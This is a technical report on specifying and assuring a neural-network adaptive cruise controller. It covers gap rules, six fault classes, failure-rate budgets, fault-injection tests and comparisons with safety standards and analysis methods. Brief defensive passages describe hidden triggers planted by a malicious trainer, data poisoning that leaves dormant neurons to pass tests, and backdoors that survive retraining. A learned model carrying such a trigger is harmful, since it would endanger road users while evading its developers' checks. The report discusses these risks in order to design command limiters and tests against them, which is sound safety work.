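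The main hazard is that the car hits the one ahead. The second is that it brakes hard for no reason and the car behind hits it. The specification needs a rule for each, as it did for the earlier example car. Burton notes that one learned model may have to meet several safety goals with conflicting acceptance criteria, and suggests treating assurance as an optimisation problem.

### Operating domain and guarantee

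The operating domain is a motorway without ice, with visibility of at least 150 metres and speeds of up to 30 m/s. Within it, the main guarantee is

gap ≥ 10 m + 1.4 s × speed,

which is 52 metres at 30 m/s and 38 metres at 20 m/s. Sasaki and colleagues use this rule, as does *OVERT* (2021), an earlier paper on verification, which requires it to hold at each of 55 consecutive steps.

The developer has to show that keeping this gap prevents a collision. Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 m/s, 52 metres apart, when the one ahead brakes at 8 m/s² and stops in 56 metres. If the cruise-controlled car reacts in 0.2 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s², it stops in 81 metres, 27 metres behind the other car. Lan and colleagues limited their simulated cruise controller to 3 m/s². With that limit, the car would need 156 metres to stop but have only 108, so the specification has to state the braking limit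 along with the gap.

While the car is reacting, the gap shrinks by 16 centimetres. A controller that followed at exactly 52 metres would break the rule every time, so it should aim for about 55.

Another driver can also break the rule by cutting in only 30 metres ahead. The guarantee can't apply at that moment, so under a separate requirement, the controller shall restore the minimum gap within 5 seconds. This is feasible because restoring the gap takes about 3.5 seconds if both cars are travelling at 30 m/s and the controller brakes at 2 m/s².

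For the second hazard, the controller shall not brake harder than 2 m/s² while the gap is above the minimum and the car ahead is at least as fast.

### How long the guarantee has to hold

In Sasaki and colleagues' scenario, the car ahead starts 79 to 100 metres away at about 32 m/s and receives a command to brake at 2 m/s². The controlled car starts at about 30 m/s, and the gap rule must hold for the next five seconds.

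This is a weak test of braking. By the benchmark's equations, a car that held its speed instead of braking would still be about 67 metres behind after five seconds, even from the closest start, and would first break the rule after about 6.6 seconds. The specification therefore starts the cars 55 metres apart and requires the rule to hold until both have stopped.

The model of the car matters as much as the duration. *NNV* (2020) describes a cruise controller of the same size, trained on a linear model of the car. With the car ahead starting at 29 to 30 m/s, the verification tool found the system safe on the linear model but unsafe on a more realistic nonlinear one. This is an accidental development fault that a proof on the linear model alone would not have revealed.

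Longer proofs on realistic models are harder to complete. In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) still call scalability the central obstacle. Some tools compute a set of possible states step by step and lose too much precision. Others encode the car and the network as one optimisation problem, which takes too long to solve for large networks. Their tool, CLIPPER, puts straight-line bounds around the curved equations of motion. It can then apply bound propagation to the car and the network together, and split either one where the bounds are too loose.

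The assessor must also check each tool's timing assumptions. Of the four tools in Sasaki and colleagues' competition, immrax models the network as updating its command continuously, so a proof from it would not account for the real car holding each command for a tenth of a second.

### One specification, six fault classes

Each row of the table follows the requirement form introduced earlier. All its figures are illustrative.

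| Fault class | Assumption | Guarantee | Rate or attacker | Required means | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental, development | Car is inside its domain; car ahead brakes at 3 to 8 m/s² | Gap rule holds | At most 1 event in 10,000 needs the emergency brake | Training on a nonlinear car model and real drives | Closed-loop proof until both cars stop; 30,000 test events without an emergency |
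| Accidental, operation | Visibility falls below 150 m | Monitor detects this within 1 second and the fallback controller takes over | At most 1 miss in 1,000 | Visibility monitor; fallback controller | 3,000 entries into fog without a miss |
| Physical | One fault in the processor, memory or lidar | Car corrects the fault or hands over within 0.3 seconds | At most 10⁻⁶ uncontrolled faults per hour | Error-correcting memory; second distance sensor | Component failure data; fault injection |
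| Malicious, development | Network may contain a hidden trigger | No network command can cause a collision | Contractor who trains the network but cannot alter other software | Command limiter outside the network; repeated training run | Tests with a substitute network that gives the worst commands |
| Malicious, operation | Car receives false data about the car ahead by radio | Gap rule holds, or the car hands over within 0.3 seconds | Person with €1,000 of radio equipment, full design knowledge and no secret keys | Signed messages; comparison with the lidar | Two weeks of attacks by independent testers |
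| Intentional, non-malicious | Team knowingly releases the car without tests on wet roads | Cruise control stays off on wet roads | No rate | Approved, dated record of the gap; software lock tied to the wipers | Audit; attempts to switch on cruise control in rain |

The command limiter in the fourth row can use a rule from *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024). If a car closes on another at relative speed *v* and can reduce that speed at a rate *B*, it needs at least *v*²/(2*B*) of distance to avoid a collision. Before accepting a command that holds the closing speed constant, the limiter checks that this distance will remain one control period later. If not, it brakes.

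Suppose the car is 9 metres behind another and closing at 10 m/s, with *B* = 6 m/s². It needs 8.3 metres but will have only 8 after another tenth of a second, so the limiter has to brake now.

*B* is the car's braking relative to the car ahead. If the car ahead is braking at 4 m/s², only 2 m/s² remains and the car needs 25 metres. If the car ahead brakes at 8 m/s², the rule doesn't work, so the limiter in this specification should compare the two cars' full stopping distances. The limiter also relies on the measured distance, so it doesn't protect against a false reading.

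### Dividing up the failure rate

Suppose the cruise controller may cause at most 10⁻⁷ collisions per hour. The developer divides this total among the accidental causes. Malicious faults and deliberate trade-offs get no share because they have no natural rate.

For operation outside the domain, suppose the car enters fog 10⁻² times per hour, or once in 100 hours. The monitor misses one entry in 1,000, and one missed entry in ten becomes unsafe because a car ahead slows down. The rate of unsafe events is

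10⁻² × 10⁻³ × 10⁻¹ = 10⁻⁶ per hour.

If the emergency brake fails independently once in 100 demands, the collision rate is 10⁻⁸ per hour. The other rows of the table use similar illustrative figures.

| Cause | Calculation | Collisions per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental development faults | 0.05 hard-braking events per hour × 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻² | 5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Leaving the operating domain | 10⁻² × 10⁻³ × 10⁻¹ × 10⁻² | 1 × 10⁻⁸ |
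| Physical faults | 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻² | 1 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Needless hard braking, whatever its accidental cause | 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour × 10⁻² chance that the driver behind hits the car | 2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Events that fit no class | Reserve | 1 × 10⁻⁸ |
| **Total** | | **10⁻⁷** |

Splitting the rate into factors avoids the 300 million failure-free hours needed to test 10⁻⁸ per hour directly. By the 3/*n* rule, testing the factors separately takes 3,000 entries into fog for the monitor, 300 demands on the emergency brake and 30 missed entries without an unsafe event, plus traffic and weather records for the first factor. But if each of the four factors has its own 95% bound, the confidence that all four hold may be only 80%. Raising this to 95% requires about 4.4/*n* instead of 3/*n*, or 4,400 entries into fog.

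The calculation also leaves out failures of the fallback controller, which takes over about 1,000 times for every entry the monitor misses. If the fallback controller failed in one handover in 1,000, with the same chance of a car slowing ahead, it would add another 10⁻⁸ collisions per hour and double the rate in that row. Its failure rate therefore must be well below one in 1,000.

In the physical row, the factor of 10⁻² applies only to faults in the processor, memory and lidar. The emergency brake uses the same discs and pads as the cruise controller, so it offers no protection if they are worn out.

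### When the same fog blinds both

The monitor estimates visibility from the lidar, and the emergency brake detects obstacles with a camera. Both sensors rely on light. In dense fog, the camera may fail to detect the car ahead. If the lidar's software discards reflections from fog droplets as noise, the monitor may fail too and report good visibility.

| Effect of the fog | Calculation | Collisions per hour |
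|---|---|---|
| Monitor and brake fail independently | 10⁻² × 10⁻³ × 10⁻¹ × 10⁻² | 10⁻⁸ |
| Brake always fails when the monitor has missed the fog | 10⁻² × 10⁻³ × 10⁻¹ × 1 | 10⁻⁶ |
| Dense fog blinds both in one entry in ten | 10⁻³ × 1 × 10⁻¹ × 1 | 10⁻⁴ |

In the second row, the emergency brake provides no protection. The third row is worse because the monitor misses every entry into dense fog, rather than one entry in 1,000 at random. The collision rate is 10,000 times the original figure, although every component could have passed its own test in ordinary fog.

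Even if dense fog blinded both the monitor and the camera in only one entry in 10,000, it would cause 10⁻⁷ collisions per hour and use up the car's whole allowance. Making either more accurate in light fog would hardly change this. The brake needs a sensor that works in dense fog, such as radar.

The specification should therefore require that the emergency brake fail in no more than 1 in 100 demands *in fog that blinds the lidar*. Testers can find or make fog dense enough to blind the lidar and stage 300 demands in it, whereas waiting for the monitor to miss 300 times would take about 300,000 entries.

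### From a system target to a detector target

A limit of one missed entry in 1,000 doesn't specify how good each visibility reading has to be. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* gives a way to work this out, using the aircraft emergency-braking alert mentioned earlier as its example. That system uses a camera to detect "No Entry" signs while the aircraft taxis, and warns the crew if it detects one.

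1. The safety assessment rates a faulty alert as a minor hazard, which aviation guidance allows at 10⁻³ per flight hour. A fault tree gives missed signs a share of 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight. The method halves this because a flight meets two signs on average, so the limit is 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation.
2. The aircraft's speed, its braking and the pilot's reaction time determine how long the system has to find the sign. In that time, it examines 12 images.
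3. The system confirms a sign if it finds one in at least six of the 12 images, so it fails if it misses seven or more.
4. If the detector misses each image independently with probability *p*, the probability of failure is

P(7 or more misses) = Σ C(12, *i*) *p*^*i* (1 − *p*)^(12 − *i*), for *i* from 7 to 12,

where C(12, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* images out of 12. This equals 2 × 10⁻⁴ when *p* is about 0.124. The paper sets the requirement at 0.1 to leave a margin.

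A detector that misses one image in ten may therefore be good enough for a system that misses fewer than one sign in 5,000. The method also requires at least 26,393 independent test images to keep the estimated error rate within 0.012 of the true rate (half the margin), with at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong.

The cruise controller's monitor can use the same calculation. Suppose it takes ten readings in a second and reports fog if at least five show visibility below 150 metres. To miss at most one in 1,000 entries into fog, it can miss up to about 14% of individual readings. The developer can work towards this target without first driving into 3,000 fog banks.

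The weakness is the assumption that images are independent. Successive images show nearly the same scene, so a detector that misses a sign in one is likely to miss it in the next. In the extreme case, the detector misses a sign in every image or in none, so a 10% miss rate per image is also a 10% miss rate per sign, which is 500 times the limit. In the same case, a fog monitor with a 14% miss rate would be at 140 times its limit. The paper accepts that the images are not independent. It allows the assumption for setting requirements but not for verifying them, so the acceptance test must still use complete entries into fog.

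The method doesn't yet cover false alarms, robustness to disturbed inputs, or networks that output a number instead of a yes or no. It can therefore help with the visibility monitor and the emergency brake's obstacle detector, but not with the cruise network's acceleration command.

### Injecting a fault for each row

The tests can use the same fault classes as the specification, because testers can inject a fault from each class and observe the controller's response. In *EAST*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) tried something similar with robot arms in a detailed simulation, but their classes describe unsafe behaviour, such as a collision or a badly timed release, rather than its causes.

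They collected 107 reports of hazards and failures from 15 papers and kept 81 as direct evidence for seven classes. One of these describes a dangerous context rather than a type of behaviour. They then linked the classes to eight faults that a program can inject:

- hiding the target object in the camera image
- removing the target from the instruction
- swapping two objects or roles in the instruction
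- moving an object
- changing its friction
- overriding the gripper's command
- delaying an arm's commands
- mistiming a handover between two arms

One injected fault can lead to several kinds of unsafe behaviour, and several faults can lead to the same one.

The program fixes each test before any run begins. After each run, it checks that the fault occurred and that the robot encountered the resulting danger. It judges safety separately from whether the robot completed its task. The study covered six tasks and two learned controllers and produced 14,728 records, including control runs, replays and tests the program rejected before running them.

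In the first experiment, 699 of 1,600 runs with an injected fault (44%) broke a safety rule. Another 531 encountered the danger without breaking a rule, and 370 failed at the task without a safety violation. All 200 runs with a mistimed handover were unsafe. None of the 1,600 control runs, in which the injection had no effect, produced a false violation report.

Tian and colleagues then gave EAST and other ways of choosing tests the same budget of 600 tests each.

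| Method | Combinations of task, controller and fault with valid evidence (out of 74) | Valid tests that broke a safety rule | Different patterns of failure found |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAST | 63 | 35% | 27 |
| Random choice among permitted faults | 53–59 | 36% | 39 |
| First applicable rule | 12 | 41% | 8 |

EAST chose tests for all 74 combinations in every repetition, but random selection found more kinds of failure. Organising tests by class therefore seems useful for covering every class, but less useful for finding unexpected failures. A developer should also run random tests. The study used only simulated robot arms, so it provides no direct evidence about cars.

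In 82 of EAST's 515 valid tests, the robot completed its task but broke a safety rule. One robot broke a rule by putting a container down in the wrong place, then completed the task. A cruise controller could similarly keep a good average gap over a journey while dropping to 20 metres for two seconds, so testers have to check the gap at every step.

For the cruise controller, the testers could inject these faults.

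| Row | Injected fault | Result that testers require |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental, development | Train a copy of the network without recordings of hard braking | The acceptance test rejects the copy |
| Accidental, operation | Add fog banks of different densities, with a slower car inside | The monitor detects the fog and the fallback controller keeps the car safe |
| Physical | Flip bits in the weights; freeze the lidar reading | The car corrects the fault or hands over within 0.3 seconds |
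| Malicious, development | Replace the network with one that always accelerates | The command limiter prevents a collision |
| Malicious, operation | Send a false position that drifts by 0.1 m per message | The gap rule holds, or the car hands over |
| Intentional, non-malicious | Submit a release with an expired approval for missing wet-road tests | The release system keeps cruise control locked on wet roads |

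A test has to inject each fault when it could do harm. Freezing the lidar reading on an empty road tests very little, since the frozen value is still correct. In Tian and colleagues' first experiment, all 1,600 injections took effect, but only 77% exposed the robot to the intended danger. The cruise controller's test report should likewise count only runs in which the car ahead was close enough for the fault to cause harm.

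Fault injection shows what happens after a fault, but not how often the fault occurs. The 44% in the robot study depends on which faults the researchers chose to inject, so it should not be used as a failure rate.

### An event that fits two rows

Suppose the car ahead broadcasts its position by radio with an error of 5 metres. Lan and colleagues point out that such an error may come from an offset in that car's sensor or from an attack on the radio link. The first cause belongs in the physical row and the second under malicious operation, though the two can look identical from inside the following car.

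The car can react safely without identifying the cause. If the message and the lidar disagree by more than 2 metres for 0.3 seconds, the car shall ignore the message and hand over to the fallback controller. This requirement applies to both rows, but the physical row needs evidence from measured sensor errors and the malicious row needs evidence from deliberate attacks.

Afterwards, the manufacturer should record the event in both the physical and attack rows until an investigation finds the cause. If it went only in the physical row, nobody would review the assumptions about attackers. Recording it only as an attack would make the sensors seem more reliable than they are. The other car's log may reveal the cause, since a sensor offset should appear there too, while a message altered in transit would differ from the log.

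### An event that fits none

Fourteen cars with the same cruise controller are driving in a line at 30 m/s. The first briefly slows by 3 m/s, and each car behind slows by 20% more than the one in front. The thirteenth slows by about 27 m/s. The fourteenth would have to slow by 32 m/s, so it stops on the motorway, and a driver coming up behind hits it.

Every car kept its minimum gap and braked gently. The hardware worked, the weather was clear, and nobody attacked the cars, skipped a test or misused the controller. Each controller satisfied its contract, and the danger came from their combined behavior.

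With hindsight, the manufacturer could call this an accidental development fault, because the specification should have limited how much a car amplifies the slowing of the car ahead. But the people who wrote that row hadn't thought of such a limit, so they could not have tested for it. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* lists unintended interactions between systems as a cause of failure separate from component failures and development errors.

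The specification therefore needs a requirement that doesn't depend on any fault class. The car shall store its sensor readings and commands whenever the emergency brake activates, the gap rule fails, the car stops on a motorway or a collision occurs. The manufacturer shall assign each event to a row within 30 days. Any collision that fits no row counts against the reserve of 10⁻⁸ per hour, and the manufacturer shall write a new requirement for it. Here, the new requirement would be that a car shall not slow by more than the car ahead did, unless it must to keep the minimum gap. Testers would check this with a line of at least 14 simulated cars, because a test with two cars would show only a slightly larger dip in speed.

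## Comparison with safety standards and other ways of organising requirements

A car maker that adopted the cruise controller's specification would still have to satisfy the industry's standards. These cover most of the same six fault classes, but across several documents that different committees wrote for different problems. Safety researchers have also proposed organising requirements by something other than the cause of a failure.

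### Road vehicles

IEC 61508 (second edition, 2010) is the general functional-safety standard for electronic systems, and ISO 26262 (second edition, 2018) adapts it for road vehicles. Both separate *random hardware failures* from *systematic failures*. A random hardware failure, such as a memory cell wearing out, happens at an unpredictable time, but engineers can estimate the rate of such failures. A systematic failure comes from a mistake in design, production or procedure, and recurs whenever the same conditions occur. To limit systematic failures, developers follow prescribed methods, which are stricter when the risk is higher.

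ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, but a car may hit a lorry because its training data contained no such lorry, even though its processor and program worked as intended. ISO 21448 (2022) covers these cases under the name "safety of the intended functionality". Its central terms, *functional insufficiency* and *triggering condition*, match those in Burton's causal model. *Introducing The ML FMEA*, by Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues, points out that ISO 21448 expects developers to look for insufficiencies in the specification of machine learning and in its data.

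ISO 21448 also sorts driving situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. The developer corrects known hazards and searches for unknown ones. For the example car, fog is a known hazard, while a type of vehicle that nobody has built yet is an unknown one.

The same standard covers misuse that the manufacturer could reasonably foresee, such as a driver who stops watching the road because the automation usually works. It does not cover a driver who defeats the sensor that checks for hands on the wheel. Both drivers may act deliberately without meaning harm, so fault classes would group them together.

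ISO/SAE 21434 (2021) deals with attacks. Engineers list what needs protection, such as the network's weights, work out how someone could attack it, and grade each attack by its harm and difficulty. The standard covers suppliers as well as cars in service, so it applies to both hidden triggers and false radio messages.

| Fault class | Main standard | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental, development | ISO 26262 or ISO 21448 | Systematic failure or functional insufficiency |
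| Accidental, operation | ISO 21448 | Triggering condition |
| Physical | ISO 26262 | Random hardware failure with a target rate |
| Malicious, development or operation | ISO/SAE 21434 | Threat with a grade for harm and difficulty |
| Intentional, non-malicious | ISO 21448 for drivers, ISO 26262 for developers | Foreseeable misuse, or departure from a required process |

Mislabelled recordings could come under ISO 26262, because somebody made a mistake, or under ISO 21448, because the resulting network performs poorly. If separate teams handle the two standards, each may assume the other checks the labels. A list of fault classes can prevent this by naming the team responsible for each cause.

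The standards also grade risk, which fault classes do not. ISO 26262 grades every hazard by the severity of the harm, how often the situation arises and whether the driver could still prevent an accident. The same labelling mistake therefore calls for much stricter work in a brake controller than in a seat heater. The fault class is the same in both products, so the developer can't use it to decide how strict to be.

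### Standards for learned components

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers artificial intelligence in road vehicles. It supplements the older standards. The ISO draft contains clauses on applying ISO 26262 to AI systems and on connecting this work to safety activities for the whole vehicle.

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence. Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), usually called TR 5469, applies across industries. The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted its text unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). An annex explains which software techniques in IEC 61508 suit learned components. Error-detecting codes and a guaranteed maximum cycle time apply unchanged. Formal proof is possible for parts of a system but hardly for the whole. Requirements can be difficult to trace when they involve a concept as hard to specify as "pedestrian".

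TR 5469 distinguishes fault detection during training from fault detection in use, which resembles the division between development and operational faults. Its examples include shifts in the operating domain, new objects and changed traffic rules. Avizienis and colleagues would usually call these activation patterns, not faults.

Two suggestions in the Bureau of Indian Standards text need care. The first is to let the system degrade gracefully when the network becomes less certain of its output, but Mohseni and colleagues warned that a network's confidence does not reliably predict its failures. The second is a defence against poisoned training data. The text describes attackers who leave neurons dormant so that the network passes ordinary tests, and it recommends removing unused neurons and briefly retraining on protected data. This may help against a simple attack, but Goldwasser and colleagues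 proved that a malicious trainer can build a network that further training leaves unchanged.

As a technical report, TR 5469 only provides information, but its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will contain requirements. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* describes the first part of TS 22440 as requirements for use alongside existing functional-safety standards, and BSI's *Artificial intelligence* describes the second as guidance. The third part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, gives examples and was still a committee draft when comments closed in April 2026. According to BSI, the series will also discuss how security threats can affect safety.

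Schmitt and colleagues criticise ISO 21448, TR 5469, ISO/PAS 8800 and UL 4600 (a standard for autonomous products) for requiring rigour in machine learning without prescribing specific techniques. A developer who complies with the wording must therefore still decide how to check labels or how many drives in rain are enough.

### Aviation and space

Aviation is still working on its first standard for machine learning. A joint committee of SAE International, an engineering society, and EUROCAE, a European body for aviation standards, has been drafting it since 2019 as ARP6983 and ED-324. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft. That August, slides from SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), published in June 2026, still lists the document as under development, and EUROCAE's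 *WG-114* page gives a target date of 31 December 2026.

EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, proposed its first AI rules in November 2025. They cover assurance, human factors and ethics for systems that assist people or work with them. The agency had not yet responded to public comments as of September 2026, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

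CAPA reported that EASA also opened a consultation in June 2026 on a new version of its concept paper. The paper now includes reinforcement learning, which matters for neural controllers because many drone controllers are trained with it.

The European Cooperation for Space Standardization published a machine learning handbook for spacecraft in November 2024. Its handbooks give guidance and become binding only if a customer writes their contents into a contract.

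### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure. Its fourth paragraph covers "errors, faults or inconsistencies" in the system or its environment, and lists backup and fail-safe plans as possible measures. For systems that keep learning after deployment, developers must also reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into later inputs.

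The fifth paragraph deals with outsiders who try to change how the system behaves. It lists data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, and inputs designed to cause mistakes, among other attacks. The Act therefore separates accidents from attacks, but groups attacks on training with attacks on the system in use.

Lost rain recordings would come under the fourth paragraph and sabotaged ones under the fifth. Neither paragraph specifically mentions a team that knowingly skips its rain trials. In that case, a regulator would more likely rely on the Act's separate duties on risk management and data quality.

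Amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed these duties, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* in The National Law Review (July 2026). The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act itself, such as safety components in the supply of water or gas, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already need outside assessment under EU safety law, such as many medical devices.

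Article 15 does not apply directly to cars or aircraft, which have their own approval rules. Instead, the European Commission must, under the Act, take such requirements into account when it writes new rules for those products. The example car's manufacturer therefore can't rely on either date.

### Four other starting points

| Structure | Starts from | Produces |
|---|---|---|
| Life-cycle stage | Safety requirements for the whole system | A safety case, which is a written argument with its evidence |
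| Failure mode | A step in training, or a function of the product | A list of ways it can go wrong, with their effects |
| Contribution to hazards | The network's output and its effect on the system | Four kinds of hazardous output, each needing an argument that it is under control |
| Unsafe control action | Accidents to prevent and a diagram of who controls what | Scenarios in which a command leads to an accident |

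AMLAS is the main example of the life-cycle structure. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into six stages: defining the scope, writing requirements for the learned component, preparing data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage has a template for part of the safety case. If the team finds a weakness during verification, it returns to an earlier stage.

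Their example is a road-sign detector that may recognise a sign correctly but put it in the wrong place, so that a car stops abruptly on a motorway for a sign that applies only to the exit. AMLAS readily leads to a requirement on the sign's position, because developers using it start with what the whole car must not do and then work out what this means for the detector. A developer who starts with fault classes could check every label for the right type of sign without ever setting a limit on the sign's position.

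AMLAS is less likely than the fault-class structure to lead to requirements for hidden triggers or flipped bits, because none of its stages specifically addresses attackers or hardware. It also focuses on supervised learning that finishes before deployment, so a controller trained by reinforcement learning would need an adapted version. However, developers have already applied AMLAS in healthcare, cars and aerospace, while the fault-class structure has no comparable record.

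Security standards can follow the life cycle too. Help Net Security's *A new European standard outlines security requirements for AI* (2026) describes ETSI EN 304 223, which groups 13 principles into five phases from design to end of life. Sorting faults into development and operation makes it easy to overlook the last phase. An attacker could buy a scrapped car, copy its weights and study them to attack cars still on the road. A useful requirement is that the manufacturer shall erase the weights before disposal, or encrypt them with a key that nobody can extract from the car.

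### Failure modes of training and of functions

A *failure modes and effects analysis* (FMEA) lists how each part of a product or process could go wrong. Schmitt and colleagues apply it to eleven steps of machine learning, from requesting data to analysing feedback after deployment. For each possible failure, the team estimates severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, multiplies the three scores and deals with the highest-scoring failures first.

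This method is good at finding small practical problems in training. For example, if a data request is late, the recordings may come from the wrong season. Sensor manufacturers may also update their firmware during development and change the format or resolution of the data. The example car's developer could require that every recording include the sensor's firmware version and that the training data include recordings made with the version installed in the car. The fault class "accidental development fault" also covers this problem, but gives the developer no particular reason to think of firmware.

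The method would probably not find the line of fourteen cruise-controlled cars in which each car slows more than the one ahead, because every step of training could have gone perfectly. Its scoring can also rate a fatal problem and a moderate one equally. On the usual scales from 1 to 10, a fatal problem that is rare but hard to detect scores 10 × 1 × 10 = 100, and a moderate problem can score 4 × 5 × 5 = 100.

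An FMEA can also start with a function. *Extending the function failure modes taxonomy for intelligent systems with embedded AI components* (Campean, Yildirim and colleagues, 2024) extends a car industry list of seven failure modes: no function, partial, degraded, intermittent, unintended, exceeding and delayed. It adds an eighth, early function, because different teams might otherwise classify the same early output differently.

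They applied the list to a cruise controller that reads speed-limit signs and reports each limit and the distance to it. Drivers of such cars have complained of missed signs and of sudden braking after the system misread a limit. The two outputs can fail separately, so the controller may report the right limit with the wrong distance.

Suppose a car has to slow from 30 to 22 m/s before a sign and brakes at 2 m/s², which takes 104 metres. If the system overestimates its distance to the sign by 40 metres, the car starts braking only 64 metres before the sign and passes it at about 25 m/s. If the system underestimates the distance by 100 metres, the car slows far too early, which the driver behind may not expect. The list leads directly to requirements for both errors.

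Identifying failure modes doesn't lead to requirements about their causes. A misread speed limit is the same failure mode whether the training labels were wrong or someone put a sticker on the sign. The developer would need a separate analysis to decide between checking labels and testing against attackers. Campean and colleagues did include outside disturbances as a complementary part of their approach, but an accident and an attack can still fall under the same failure mode.

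### Accurate outputs that cause harm

*Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components* (Smith, Denney and Pai, 2020) sorts hazardous outputs by two properties. An output is *accurate* if it is close enough to the correct answer or, in reinforcement learning, earns the most reward. It is *expected* if the network behaves as it did during validation. Combining the two properties gives four modes, each of which can make the system unsafe.

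These failures are unusual because the outputs are accurate. One of their examples is a lane-keeping system on a road where workers have moved the lane markings. The network correctly measures the distance to the old markings, and the car drifts into the next lane. In another, a drone learns to avoid collisions by banking left, which earns full reward in training. When another aircraft suddenly approaches head-on, the rules of the air require both to turn right, so banking left may cause a collision.

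A developer who compares outputs only with labels or rewards would miss both problems. With this method, the developer must ask whether a correct output could be dangerous. That question might also have exposed the danger in the line of fourteen cars, each of which kept its gap correctly. The method may therefore make it easier than fault classes do to identify a requirement limiting how much each car amplifies the slowing of the one ahead.

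The modes are less useful for choosing evidence, because a flipped bit, a wrong label and a hidden trigger can all lead to an unexpected output with an error, but each needs different evidence. Smith and colleagues intended their modes to supplement an FMEA, not replace it. They think prevention will work for many expected outputs, while unexpected ones will depend more on detection and recovery during use.

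### Unsafe control actions

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) treats safety as a problem of control. Nancy Leveson at MIT developed it because accidents can happen even when every component works. The analyst lists the accidents to prevent and draws a diagram of the controllers, their commands and their feedback. The analyst then checks whether it could be dangerous to omit each command, to give it at all, to give it at the wrong time, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long, and works out how each dangerous case could arise.

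STPA exposes an omission in the cruise controller's specification. To keep the controller off wet roads, the specification includes a software lock that switches cruise control off when the wipers come on. Suppose rain starts during a drive and the wipers come on when the car is 55 metres behind another that has begun to brake at 2 m/s², while the driver is looking at the navigation screen. If the car then coasts and loses only 0.5 m/s each second, it hits the car ahead after about 8.6 seconds.

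No part has failed. The lock worked as intended, but it gave the "off" command when the driver wasn't ready. The missing requirement is that if rain starts during use, the car shall warn the driver and keep its distance with the fallback controller until the driver takes over. A developer who worked through the fault classes would have less reason to notice that this requirement is missing, because in that scheme the lock is a remedy for untested conditions and not another controller.

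STPA has no list of training faults. An analyst might write that the network fails to brake because it "does not recognise the vehicle", but would then have to look elsewhere for possible reasons, such as unsynchronised clocks or near-identical images in the training and test sets. STPA also gives no failure rates, so the developer can't use it to work out how many test encounters they need.

### Comparing methods on one system

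Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2019), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA Safety Analysis Methods*, applied both methods to the same forward collision avoidance system and obtained similar results overall. They did not include fault classes, so their study can't show whether these would have added anything. Campean and colleagues' cruise-controller case demonstrates one method, so it shows that engineers can use the list of failure modes, but not how many problems another method would have found.

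It is therefore still unknown whether organising requirements by fault class covers more hazards than the other methods do. The examples above show only that each method can lead to a particular requirement, and an experienced engineer might find the same requirement with any of them. A fair test would have separate teams each apply one method to the same neural controller, with the same time and information, and compare the hazards their requirements address. It should also include problems that were discovered only after the controller entered service, because the researchers would otherwise tend to choose hazards that suit the methods they know.

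### Limiting trust in the network

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, question how much effort should go into the network. In the "trustworthiness" approach, developers train, test and analyse the network until they have good reason to rely on it. In the "dependability" approach, they assume as little as possible about the network and surround it with simpler components, called guards, that can block or replace its commands. Bloomfield and Rushby favour the second approach but regard the two as ends of a spectrum.

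They argue that engineers need a nearly complete understanding of any critical component, which they consider infeasible for machine learning. Part of the reason engineers need this understanding is statistical. If a system has run for *n* hours without failing and engineers know nothing else about it, it has only about a 50% chance of running for another *n* hours without failing. If careful analysis has made them 95% confident that it contains no dangerous faults, they can expect it to run for another 10*n* hours without failing.

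A short calculation shows where this confidence comes from. Let *p* be the probability that the system has no dangerous faults and λ its failure rate if it does have some. After *n* hours without a failure, the probability of another 10*n* is

[*p* + (1 − *p*)e^(−11λ*n*)] / [*p* + (1 − *p*)e^(−λ*n*)].

When *p* = 0.95, this is at least 96% for any value of λ. But it would have been at least 95% without any testing, because a system with no faults never fails. Nearly all of the confidence therefore comes from the analysis.

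The calculation is of little use for the example car's network. Its developer already accepts up to one violation in 10,000 encounters, so nobody would claim with 95% confidence that it has no dangerous faults. Such a claim may be reasonable for a command limiter that only compares two stopping distances. Bloomfield and Rushby also say developers can start with a modest claim and extend it as the system spends more time in service. About 10,000 hours of testing might support the first 100,000 hours of service, but only after prior analysis of a kind that may not be possible for a learned component.

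If a guard can stop every dangerous command, the cause of the command matters less. The guard applies the same limit whether the cause is a wrong label, a flipped bit or a hidden trigger, and the test in which a substitute network gives the worst possible commands covers all three. This is a strong reason to write some requirements without naming a fault class.

The cause still affects how often the car needs the guard. Suppose the guard fails in one of every 100 cases where the car needs it. If the network gives a dangerous command in one encounter in 10,000, the combined failure probability is 10⁻⁶ per encounter. If badly labelled data raise the network's rate to one in 1,000, the combined probability rises to 10⁻⁵ with the same guard. This multiplication is not valid for a hidden trigger.

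A guard also has to detect what is happening around the car. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that this is often difficult without machine learning, since a conventional program can't easily recognise other vehicles in a camera image. They suggest several layers of guards, with learned ones near the network and simpler, conventional ones behind them. They also consider very narrow operating domains, which they call micro-ODDs, and components that work in different ways.

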